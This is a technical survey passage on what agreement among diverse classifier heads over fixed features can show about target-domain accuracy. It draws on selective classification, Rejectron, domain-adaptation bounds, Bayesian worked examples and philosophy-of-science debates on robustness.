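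With labels for only 50 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the certificate covered up to 80% of the images, but choosing the labelled images differently reduced this to 14%. If a labelled and an unlabelled image collide, as inputs do in Example A, the distance between their features is zero and the certificate is at its strongest. Khosravani states that the certificate establishes agreement, and that correctness needs further assumptions, such as features that keep the classes apart.

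The bottom row of the table shows the opposite extreme, a class that contains every possible labelling. The source labels then constrain only the source examples. Benoit and colleagues point out that with $q$ possible labels and $n$ new inputs, all $q^n$ labellings of those inputs remain consistent with the source data. The rules that fit the source data therefore never all agree on a new input, so the theorem never applies to one.

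Agreement can be informative about new inputs only if the hypothesis class is restricted, and that restriction may exclude the intended concept. Large neural networks are almost unrestricted, as Benoit and colleagues note, so agreement between them mostly reflects which rules training favours. With linear heads on a frozen backbone, the whole version space (every head that fits the training data) can agree on a new input, and El-Yaniv and Wiener's test can confirm that it does. The main doubt is then whether a linear head can express the intended concept.

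### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

A classifier that may decline to answer is judged by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *risk*, the error rate on those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener study the noise-free case, in which some rule in the class produces all the labels. Their strategy applies the unanimity principle to classification by answering only where the whole version space agrees, so its risk is exactly zero. They prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero risk has higher coverage.

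How much it answers depends on the size of the class. For a finite class and $m$ training examples, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|\mathcal{F}|, |\mathcal{X}|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of rules and $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of possible inputs. Take 1,000 training examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and a large number of possible inputs. A class of 100 rules then guarantees a coverage of 92.8%, while a class of 1,000 rules guarantees only 30.4%. This bound applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. On target data from elsewhere the risk is still zero, but the coverage can be anything.

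Infinite classes have no such guarantee in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the data on two curved arcs in a plane, one for each label, that a straight line can separate. The linear rules that fit a finite sample agree only inside polygons whose corners lie on the arcs. A new point on an arc almost surely falls outside these polygons, so the strategy never gives an answer, even though the true rule is in the class. For data from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, however, they obtain a useful coverage guarantee.

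Zero risk is no longer guaranteed if the true rule is outside the class. In Example B, the strategy answers all 400 target inputs with a risk of 25%. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that the class contains the true rule. They show that, under a technical condition on the learning problem, a classifier allowed to abstain can match the best rule in the class, though not necessarily the true rule, on the inputs it answers. Here "best" means best on the distribution that supplied the training data. In Example B, a classifier that matches the best linear rule on the source data repeats that rule's error at (1,1). *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) calls it "a fairly strong assumption in itself" that the class contains the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest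 possible risk.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, address target data that differ arbitrarily from the source data. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier $h$ on the source labels. It then searches the hypothesis class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the source inputs and disagrees with it on as many target inputs as possible. Rejectron abstains wherever the two differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs. D-BAT finds its second model by much the same search, but keeps that model as a candidate for the right answer instead of using it to decide where to abstain.

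The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs, counting only those it still answers. The true rule fits the source labels and disagrees with $h$ on exactly those errors, so it would be a successful challenger and the search would not have stopped. This argument requires the true rule to be in the class that Rejectron searches, and it requires the search to be exact. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the underlying optimisation problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Training a neural network to disagree at best approximates an exact search.

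For linear rules in a plane, with a million source examples and a million target examples, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees with 95% probability that Rejectron gives wrong answers on at most 3.7% of target inputs and abstains on at most 1.9% of inputs like the source data. The limit on wrong answers no longer holds if the concept is not linear. In Example B, Rejectron finds no challenger, never abstains and is wrong on 25% of the target inputs.

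Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse what happens when no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose some rule has an error rate of at most $\eta$ on the source data and at most $\tilde\eta$ on the target data. A suitably tuned Rejectron then has a target error of at most

$$2\sqrt{2\eta} + 2\tilde\eta$$

plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. They also construct cases in which no algorithm can bring the expected total of target errors and source abstentions below $\tilde\eta$, or below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$ if that is larger. In both of the worked examples a rule fits the source data perfectly, so $\eta = 0$. The best $\tilde\eta$ for such a rule is 0.25 in Example B and 0.5 in Example A, which gives limits of 50% and 100%. The limit of 100% is no guarantee at all. A user would also need to know $\tilde\eta$ to calculate either limit, and without target labels there is no direct way to measure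 it.

A variant called URejectron ignores the source labels when it decides where to abstain. It looks for any two rules in the class that agree on the source inputs and disagree on many target inputs. This helps in Example B. The linear rules "always 0" and "both bits are 1" agree on all three source points and differ at (1,1), so URejectron abstains there and avoids every error. The theorem does not guarantee this, because the intended concept is still outside the class. In Example A, URejectron never abstains, because every feature value in the target data also occurs in the source data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the variant may also abstain unnecessarily.

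Later work has mostly kept the assumption that the true labeling rule is in the class. Klivans and colleagues compare Rejectron's kind of guarantee with a coarser one, in which an algorithm accepts or rejects the whole target set. They prove that, with no assumptions about the data distributions, an efficient algorithm for either task yields one for the other. Both definitions assume that the labels come from a rule in the class, as does *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026). *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also covers the case in which no rule in the class is perfect, but its error and abstention rates then depend on a quantity $\lambda$ that reflects how well a single rule can do on source and target data together.

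*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves that users cannot, in general, test the assumption first, even with labelled data. The proof uses a class with one rule, which always predicts ½. If every label is a fresh coin flip between 0 and 1, the class contains the best possible prediction, ½. If each input instead has a fixed label of 0 or 1, chosen once at random, ½ is far from the correct label for every input. The two cases look identical until some input appears twice. With enough possible inputs, a sample of a given size almost never contains a repeat, so no test can do much better than guessing.

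## What can agreement show if the concept may be inexpressible?

The proof behind the unanimity principle fails once the intended concept may lie outside the hypothesis class. Agreement still carries some information, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Take two heads and two possible labels. Where the heads disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

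$$\tfrac12 \Pr[\text{the heads disagree}] + \Pr[\text{both heads are wrong}].$$

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) builds on the same identity for any weighted collection of classifiers. A user can measure the first term without labels, but not the second, which is the shared error. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls it "hardly conceivable" to estimate the shared error, without extra assumptions, on target inputs that the source data doesn't cover.

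If the heads agree on all the target data, the first term is zero and every remaining error is shared. In Example A, where the heads receive only the background $u$ and not the animal $w$, the shared error is 50%. If the backbone keeps both properties, a head for $u$ and a head for $w$ disagree on half the photographs and are never both wrong on the same one. Agreement therefore rules out unshared errors but does not determine the size of the shared error.

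### A bound with one term that users cannot measure

Learning theorists study this situation under the name *domain adaptation*: a classifier learns from labelled source data and then has to work on target data with few labels or none. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a rule $h$ on source and target data. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the unlabelled data grow, every $h$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

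$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{F}\Delta\mathcal{F}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term, half the divergence, measures how much the source and target data differ in how often pairs of rules disagree. For each pair of rules in $\mathcal{F}$, there is a gap between their disagreement rate on the source data and their disagreement rate on the target data, and the term is the largest gap over all pairs. It depends only on the rules' outputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it, although finding the pair with the largest gap can be computationally hard.

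The last term is the smallest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\varepsilon_S(f) + \varepsilon_T(f)\big].$$

$\lambda$ measures how far the class is from containing a rule that works on both sets of data. It is zero if the intended concept is expressible and the source labels are correct.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule that achieves the minimum. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $f^*$ is also wrong there or the two rules disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(f^*)$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $f^*$ disagree on the target data. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source data by at most half the divergence. On the source data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(f^*)$. Combining these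 inequalities gives the bound.

Measuring $\lambda$ requires the target error of $f^*$, and hence target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible because one rule, counting positive words in favour and negative words against, probably works for every type of product. That belief about English is plausible, but it did not come from the unlabelled reviews.

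The bound is easy to compute for the two worked examples if we assume that half the source photographs in Example A show sand and that the three source points in Example B are equally common.

| Case | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound | Worst target error of a head that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads, backbone keeps $u$ and $w$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Example A: backbone keeps only $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
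| Example B: linear heads, XOR concept | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With both properties available, the heads for $u$ and $w$ never disagree on the source data and disagree on half the target data, so the divergence term is 0.5. A user who estimates it gets a warning. With $u$ alone, every pair of possible heads disagrees equally often on source and target data, so the divergence is zero. The head that outputs $u$ has a source error of 0 and a target error of 0.5, and the other three functions of $u$ have a higher total error, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. Dropping $w$ leaves the bound unchanged, but all of it now comes from $\lambda$, which the user cannot estimate, instead of from the divergence.

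In Example B, half of the bound can still be observed, because the divergence term reflects the pair of linear rules that made URejectron abstain at (1,1).

### Could a cleverer method do without λ?

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can escape $\lambda$, so it is not just a by-product of this particular proof. The construction alternates source and target inputs along a line and uses threshold rules as the hypothesis class. All source inputs have label 0. The target inputs all have label 0 in one version of the problem and label 1 in the other. No input occurs in both source and target, so none changes its label between them. The divergence is tiny because a threshold can barely separate the interleaved source and target points.

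A learner receives the same data in both versions. Whatever classifier it produces, the target errors in the two versions add up to 100%, so the error is 50% or more in at least one of them. This holds for any learner, including one that trains a thousand heads and measures how much they agree. Because $\lambda$ is 0 in the first version and close to 1 in the second, the example also shows that unlabelled target data don't determine $\lambda$.

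Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that no bound is possible without assumptions and look for an assumption that is easier to believe. Their method trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on target data, much as D-BAT does. The critic's score is its disagreement rate on the target data minus its disagreement rate on the source data. The bound on the first classifier's target error is that classifier's source error plus this score.

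The bound holds if the critic scores at least as high as the intended concept would in its place. This condition is weaker than expressibility, because the critic can meet it with a different rule that departs from the classifier as much as the concept does. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true rule is never chosen to be the worst case for a given classifier, so a critic found by searching for the worst case should usually score at least as high as the true rule would.

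On 11 image datasets, the bound held in every test that used the network's full features, but it overstated the error by an average of 28 percentage points for ordinarily trained features. A tighter version, which gives the critic only the network's final output scores, held in 98.9% of tests on ordinary features but in only 75% on features trained to make source and target data look alike. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness, because such training removes the differences a critic would use. As they gave the critic fewer dimensions of the features, the bound kept shrinking and eventually became false.

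The method fails on the worked examples for the same reason. In Example A, no function of $u$ scores above zero, so the method would certify an error of 0% when the true error is 50%. In Example B, the best linear critic can differ at (1,1) only by also differing at one source point, so its score is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac1{12}$, or about 17%, while the true error is 25%. The experiments are good evidence that rich pre-trained features usually give the critic enough flexibility. They are less reassuring to someone who suspects that a particular backbone has dropped a particular property.

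### Where the features lose the concept

The $\lambda$ bound applies both to rules on the original inputs and to heads on fixed features, so we can compare the two to see what is lost by fixing the features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that moving from the full class of rules on the inputs to heads on one set of features never raises the divergence or lowers $\lambda$, because the heads are a subset of the full class and so include fewer pairs of rules that could disagree and fewer rules that could do well.

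The extreme case is a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, in which a feature map makes the source and target inputs overlap exactly. They calculate that $\lambda$ is 0 before the map and 1 after it. For a head that fits the source data, the first two terms of the bound are then zero, and $\lambda$ alone accounts for the target error of 100%.

A user who knows how common each label is in the target data can sometimes detect such a loss. If the features have the same distribution in source and target data, a head must predict "camel" equally often on both. Suppose camels make up 50% of the source photographs and 90% of the target photographs. The head's two error rates must add up to at least 40%, so a head with no source errors is wrong on at least 40% of the target data. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind that also covers features that match only approximately.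 They note that the bound is zero for their own counterexample, where the two labels are equally common in both source and target data. It is also zero for Example A.

Johansson and colleagues give an example even closer to Example A. The inputs are points in a square, labeled by whether they lie in the upper half. Source points occupy the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points occupy the other two. A backbone that keeps only the vertical coordinate allows a head with no errors on either set. One that keeps only the horizontal coordinate also allows a head with no source errors, but that head gets every target point wrong. In both cases, the features have the same distribution in source and target data, so the user can't distinguish the good backbone from the bad one using anything they can observe.

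They then isolate the loss in a term of its own. For a head on features $\phi$, let $L_S(z)$ be its error rate on source inputs with feature value $z$, and $L_T(z)$ its error rate on target inputs with that value. The *information loss* is the average gap over the target data:

$$\eta_\phi = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim T}\big[L_T(z) - L_S(z)\big].$$

Their bound on the target error has three parts. The first is the source error, reweighted to match how often each feature value occurs in the target data. The second is a penalty for target features that are rare or absent in the source data. The third is $\eta_\phi$, which they label "unobservable".

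In Example A, the first two parts are zero. For each background, the head's error rate is 0 on the source data and 50% on the target data, so $\eta_\phi$ is 0.5. The mixture of photographs behind a single feature value has changed, although each photograph keeps its label. The value "green ground" occurs only with cows in the source data, but with equal numbers of cows and camels in the target data.

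In Example B, by contrast, the features merge no inputs, so $\eta_\phi$ is zero. A quarter of the target data lies at (1,1), so the penalty for unfamiliar features is 0.25, which equals the true error. More generally, if inputs with different intended labels always have different features and the heads fit the source data, errors can occur only at feature values that the source data lack. A user could look for such values, but this helps less with images, because almost every new image has features that never occurred before. When source and target features do not overlap at all, the penalty reaches its maximum and the bound is uninformative.

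Features trained to match the source and target distributions can still express the concept in practice. Johansson and colleagues trained such a network on handwritten digits, froze its features and fitted a new head using target labels. The new head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the features still separated the digits. This doesn't quite show that $\lambda$ was small, because that requires a single head that does well on both source and target data. The experiment also needed target labels, which a user relying on agreement doesn't have.

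### Why more heads cannot help

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, find a similar limit by studying the voters. They consider AI agents that screen documents or research papers for a human expert, and ask what the agents' agreement can reveal about their errors, even with unlimited data. Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Chang and Zhang represent this with a shared quantity $Z$ and assume that, given $Z$, the agents' outputs are independent of the truth $Y$.

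Heads on a common backbone satisfy this assumption automatically. Let $Z$ be the shared features $\phi(x)$ of a target input and $Y$ its intended label, which played no part in training. Each trained head is a function of the features, so fixing them fixes every output. Now let $A$ be any verdict computed from the outputs, such as a majority vote, and write

$$g(z) = \Pr[A = 1 \mid Z = z], \qquad q(z) = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid Z = z].$$

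The first half of their theorem gives a floor on the error. For any number of voters and any way of combining them,

$$\Pr[A \ne Y] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{q(Z),\, 1 - q(Z)\}\big].$$

To prove it, fix $Z = z$. The verdict and the truth are then independent, so they match with probability $g(z)q(z) + (1-g(z))(1-q(z))$. This is a weighted average of $q(z)$ and $1-q(z)$, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The probability of an error is therefore at least the smaller of the two, and averaging over $Z$ gives the result for any number of voters.

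In Example A, half the photographs at each background show a camel, so $q(z) = 0.5$ for both feature values and the floor is 50%. No number of heads, whatever their design and however they are combined, can get below it. In Example B, the features determine the label, so the floor is zero if $Z$ stands for the features. But every linear head that fits the source data outputs "$a$ or $b$", so $Z$ can also stand for that single output. The intended label is always 0 when the output is 0, but it is also 0 for a third of the 300 points, out of 400, where the output is 1. The floor is then 25% for any number of linear heads that fit the source data.

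The second half of the theorem concerns what a user could learn from the outputs, whose distribution depends on the features and the heads but not on $q$. The truth behind every feature value could therefore change without changing anything the user sees. At a fixed $z$, the accuracy of the verdict changes linearly from $1-g(z)$ when $q(z)=0$ to $g(z)$ when $q(z)=1$. If the heads and the voting rule are deterministic, $g(z)$ is always 0 or 1, and the overall accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on $q$.

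Three versions of the target data in Example A illustrate this. Each has 200 photographs of grass and 200 of sand.

| Animals in the target photographs | Labels from every head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only cows on grass, only camels on sand | 200 "cow", 200 "camel" | 100% |
| Both animals equally common on each background | 200 "cow", 200 "camel" | 50% |
| Only camels on grass, only cows on sand | 200 "cow", 200 "camel" | 0% |

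Any statistic computed from the outputs has the same value in all three rows. This includes the mutual information that DivDis penalises and the distances it uses to rank examples.

This also limits the statistical methods that estimate voters' error rates from how they agree, the best known of which is Dawid and Skene's. Chang and Zhang explain that, under suitable conditions, these methods recover error rates relative to the hidden quantity $Z$. Treating $Z$ as the truth is a further assumption that we can't test from the outputs. In Example A, a model in which the heads make no errors would fit the outputs perfectly, because every head identifies the background without error.

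Scoring heads by agreement can even rank a correct head last. Suppose the features do contain both properties, and two of three heads compute $u$ while the third computes $w$. The third head is always right, but it ranks last because it disagrees with the majority on half the photographs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which disagreement with the consensus counts every error that only the candidate makes and subtracts the errors it shares with the consensus.

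### What the source labels add

Chang and Zhang's theorem leaves $q$ free, but a user of DivDis or D-BAT has source labels. Those labels fix $q$ on the source data, but they constrain it on the target data only where the inputs that the backbone merges have the same label, or at least the same mixture of labels, as in the source data.

If this holds and the heads fit the source labels without error, every head is right at each feature value that occurred in the source data, and the user does not need agreement to establish that. At new feature values, agreement is evidence only if the head class contains the concept. If the mixture of labels does change, as in Example A, the source labels do not establish whether the heads are right at the familiar feature values either, and all three rows of the table remain possible.

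Other knowledge about the labels can reveal some of the errors that models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. Among 15 models, with a correction for their tendency to answer "yes", up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to establish that at least 11% were false.

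The same idea works for heads. Suppose a photographer supplies pairs of pictures, one of a cow and one of a camel, without saying which is which. If both animals stand on grass, every head in Example A answers "cow" twice, and this shared contradiction exposes a shared error. If the cow stands on sand and the camel on grass, the heads answer "camel" and "cow". Both answers are wrong, but the check misses the errors because the answers differ, as they should. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *flip*. They prove that, without labels, the rate of shared contradictions is the highest lower bound on shared error that the answers to such pairs support. When models are trained to give consistent answers to the pairs, their errors are mostly flips, so the check detects least in the models that look most coherent.

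### A fact about the version space

If an exact test, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener's for linear heads, shows that all heads in the version space agree on the target data, then the intended concept either gives the same labels as they do or lies outside the version space. The agreement doesn't make either possibility more likely without a further assumption about how the features relate to the concept.

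The result does predict that any further head from the same class that fits the same labels on the same features will give the same answers. And if a user knows from other evidence that a particular rival rule, such as classifying by animal, belongs to the version space, that rule must also give the labels the heads gave.

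## How much should agreement raise confidence?

Agreement can be evidence without being proof, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis before an observation by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies the rule to checks on unreliable problem-solvers. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which correct answers pass divided by the rate at which wrong ones do, so passing is evidence of correctness only if correct answers pass more often than wrong ones.

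Agreement among diverse heads can make it less likely that the intended concept is expressible, yet more likely that the head the user ends up with is right. The user has to keep these two hypotheses apart.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the concept is expressible. If it is, the heads would have only a 30% chance of agreeing on the target data, because a rival rule usually fits the source labels too. If it isn't, they would have a 90% chance of agreeing, because a class too weak to contain the concept is often too weak to contain rivals as well.

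Suppose also that agreeing heads are always right when the concept is expressible, which assumes that the search for differing heads was thorough. When the heads disagree, the user picks one, and it is right half the time if the concept is expressible. No head is ever right about an inexpressible concept. Out of 1,000 such projects, we would expect the following:

| | Heads agree | Heads disagree |
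|---|---|---|
| Concept expressible (900 projects) | 270, all right | 630, of which 315 right |
| Concept inexpressible (100 projects) | 90, none right | 10, none right |

Before seeing whether the heads agree, the user has a 58.5% chance of getting the right concept (270 + 315 out of 1,000). The heads agree in 360 projects, and in 270 of those the concept is expressible and the heads are right. Agreement lowers the probability that the concept is expressible from 90% to 75%, but raises the probability of a correct answer from 58.5% to 75%. The odds that the concept is expressible fall from 9:1 to 3:1 because agreement is a third as likely when the concept is expressible as when it is not.

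Agreement raises the chance of a correct answer only because it rules out the 315 projects in which the user would have picked the wrong head from a set that included a right one. A user with a labelling budget could avoid those mistakes anyway. DivDis, for instance, selects the examples where the heads differ most for the user to label. If those labels always revealed the right head, the user would be right in 630 of the 640 projects with disagreement, and in 900 of the 1,000 overall. Agreement would then lower the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 75%.

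### When agreement helps little

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest, including the blind choice between disagreeing heads.

| Changed assumption | Chance of a correct answer before | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 75% |
| Concept expressible with probability 99% | 64% | 97% |
| Concept expressible with probability 70% | 45.5% | 44% |
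| Concept expressible with probability 50% | 32.5% | 25% |
| If the concept is expressible, heads agree only 5% of the time | 47% | 33% |
| If the concept is expressible, a third of agreements are search failures | 49.5% | 50% |

With the original agreement rates, the break-even point is a starting probability of about 73%. Below that, agreement should make the user less confident in the answer. Even a moderate rate of search failures, in which every head misses a concept it could have computed, cancels almost all the benefit.

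The 5% row is the most relevant to cows and camels. A user who knows that animal and background matched perfectly in the source photographs should expect the heads to disagree, because two rules fit the labels. If the heads still agree about cows on sand, the most likely explanations are that the backbone has lost one of the two properties or that training has missed one of the two rules.

### Unanimous witnesses

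In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied evidence that is suspiciously consistent. One of their examples is a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased line-up has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. They also assume that the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness speaks.

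With these rates, their formula gives a 94% probability of guilt after three witnesses have all picked the suspect, but only 59% after ten. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 fair line-ups, but in about a third of biased ones. The probability that the line-up was biased therefore rises from 1% to 9% after three unanimous witnesses and to 83% after ten. The probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, Gunn and colleagues find that ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three. They cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant was acquitted if every judge condemned him.

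A defect in the backbone resembles a biased line-up, since both produce the same agreement whatever the truth is. But witnesses at a fair line-up make mistakes at random, so a long run without one is surprising. If the source labels really do allow only one rule, a hundred heads will all compute it, and their agreement is to be expected. Adding heads therefore doesn't have to lower confidence the way adding witnesses does. Agreement among heads is suspicious when the user had good reason not to expect it.

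### Robust results and shared assumptions

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference for decades. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed that when every available model of a system is a simplification, scientists could study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all lead to a similar result, that result is *robust*, and in his phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

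Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m},$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so $\rho$ falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. Adding a limit $K$ on the prey population, with $a$ as the rate of capture, changes the ratio to

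$$\rho = r\left(\frac{b}{m} - \frac{1}{aK}\right).$$

Much of the model's other behaviour changes, but the pesticide still lowers $\rho$. The result also holds in a model that limits how much predators can eat.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models is no substitute for data. In Weisberg's account of their argument, a theorist whose models all imply a result may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees the result only in the first case. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models built around a common assumption are not independent, so if that assumption is false, all of them can be wrong.

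The first position is the unanimity principle reworded. A user who doesn't know whether the concept is expressible is in the third position.

Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that they had misread the method's purpose. Each model combines a common core $C$ with a variable part, $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on. If $C$ implies the result $R$ with every $V_i$, and the $V_i$ cover all the admissible alternatives, then $C$ alone implies $R$. Agreement thus shows that $R$ follows from the core and doesn't depend on the simplifications in any particular $V_i$. It is evidence that $R$ is true only if there are other grounds for believing the core, which Levins expected to come from observation.

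Diverse heads share the same features, form and source labels, and differ only in their weights. If the heads cover the version space, their agreement shows that what they share determines the target labels for any weights that fit the source labels. Varying the weights doesn't test whether the features are adequate, because every head uses the same features.

The dispute continues. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen argues that many criticisms are fair if robustness must make a result highly probable, but that it only has to make the result somewhat more probable than before. McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a perfect reasoner could not learn anything from the fact that a model implies a result, because that fact is a logical truth the reasoner would already know. Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and do learn from derivations.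 A user of diverse heads can give the same answer. Whether all fitting heads agree follows mathematically from the data, the features and the head class, but few users could work it out without training some heads.

### Which rivals do diverse heads rule out?

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* offers a criterion for when varied evidence supports a claim. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. The unusual shape of that plant's pollen might have explained the motion, so he tried other plants, and the grains still moved. The cause could also have been a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, and those moved too. Physicists later traced the motion to the molecules of the liquid.

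These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and conditions. Schupbach argues that they counted as diverse because each could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out. A new test rules out a rival if the observed result is very likely under the favoured explanation and very unlikely under the rival. This raises confidence in the favoured explanation more if the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well.

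In the example with assumed numbers, three explanations compete before training:

| Explanation | Before training | After the heads agree |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is expressible and the labels leave no rival | 27% | 75% |
| The concept is expressible but a rival also fits | 63% | 0% |
| The concept is inexpressible | 10% | 25% |

Agreement eliminates the middle explanation and makes the other two more likely. The first was 2.7 times as likely as the last before training and is 3 times as likely afterwards, so agreement barely helps to distinguish them. By Schupbach's criterion, agreement among diverse heads is good evidence against rival concepts that the features can express, if those concepts give different target labels. It is almost no evidence against a defect in the features. Training another head on the same backbone does little to rule out such a defect, just as testing another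 species of pollen does little to rule out a vital force in living things.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) doubts that Schupbach's account extends to most agreement among models. She imagines a detective questioning two rooms of people about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw it. If the detective knows that someone there did, and everyone independently names the same suspect, then the witness has named that suspect, whoever the witness is. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the detective learns nothing more by questioning the others after the first.

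Harris concludes that Schupbach's criterion fits neither room. In Room A, the hypothesis that several people were witnesses is false from the start, and in Room B, no rival explanation would lead the detective to expect a different second answer. Yet agreement is clearly informative in Room A. A version space that contains the intended concept is like Room A with a witness in it, because one member is right, and when all members agree, they agree with that one. When the features allow only one rule that fits, the case is like Room B, because every head gives the same answer as the first, whether or not the rule is the intended one.

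She also considers a detective who doesn't know which room they are in. A user of diverse heads is in much the same situation but has one more clue. Unanimity is certain in Room B but not in Room A, so hearing the same name repeatedly makes Room B more likely.

### Are true rules usually simple?

The best argument for trusting agreement is a principle that Rosenfeld and Garg use to support their error bound. They argue that if every reasonably simple labelling rule that approximately fits the source labels implies that a classifier has low error on the target data, it is more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complex. Otherwise, the true rule would have to be an odd one that matches the simple rules on the source data but departs from all of them on the target data.

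In Rosenfeld and Garg's method, "simple" usually refers to linear rules on the features of a network trained on the source data. They assume that these features are good enough for a simple function to stay accurate when the data change, and they cite earlier work that supports this. The assumption is plausible for familiar categories such as cows and camels, because an image network trained on a large and varied collection has probably learned features that represent them.

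The principle is much weaker for concepts that are simple to people but missing from the features. In Example A, the intended concept is a single binary property, the animal, but no function of the background computes it, however complex. The principle offers two possibilities, a low error or a very complex true rule, and neither covers this case. XOR, the concept in Example B, is also easy to state in English, but it is a linear rule only if the backbone supplies the product of the two bits as well as the bits themselves.

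Real features can have such gaps. In Khan and Šiljak's simulated robot task, the frozen image encoder had discarded much of the evidence of higher friction. People can easily understand the idea of a floor being stickier than usual, but a simple rule on those features could detect the extra friction only poorly.

So the principle is in effect an argument for starting with a high probability that the concept, or something close to it, is expressible. That probability must be based on something other than the agreement, such as a track record. But Rosenfeld and Garg observe that relying on a method because it worked in past experiments means assuming that whatever made it work will hold for future data. Success with everyday image categories is a good reason to expect a backbone to represent camels, but a poor reason to expect it to represent friction. If a user starts at 99% for camels and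 50% for friction, and keeps the other assumed numbers, the same agreement leaves them 97% confident about camels and 25% confident about friction.

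## What do experiments show about restricted features and heads?

How much we should trust agreement between heads depends on how likely their features were to contain the intended concept. Researchers can estimate this on benchmarks, where they have labels for the target data. They freeze a trained network, fit a new linear head to its features using labelled examples that break the usual correlation, and check how well the new head computes the concept. If it does well, the features already contained what a linear head needed to compute the concept, even if the original head never used it.

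### Features often keep what a classifier ignores

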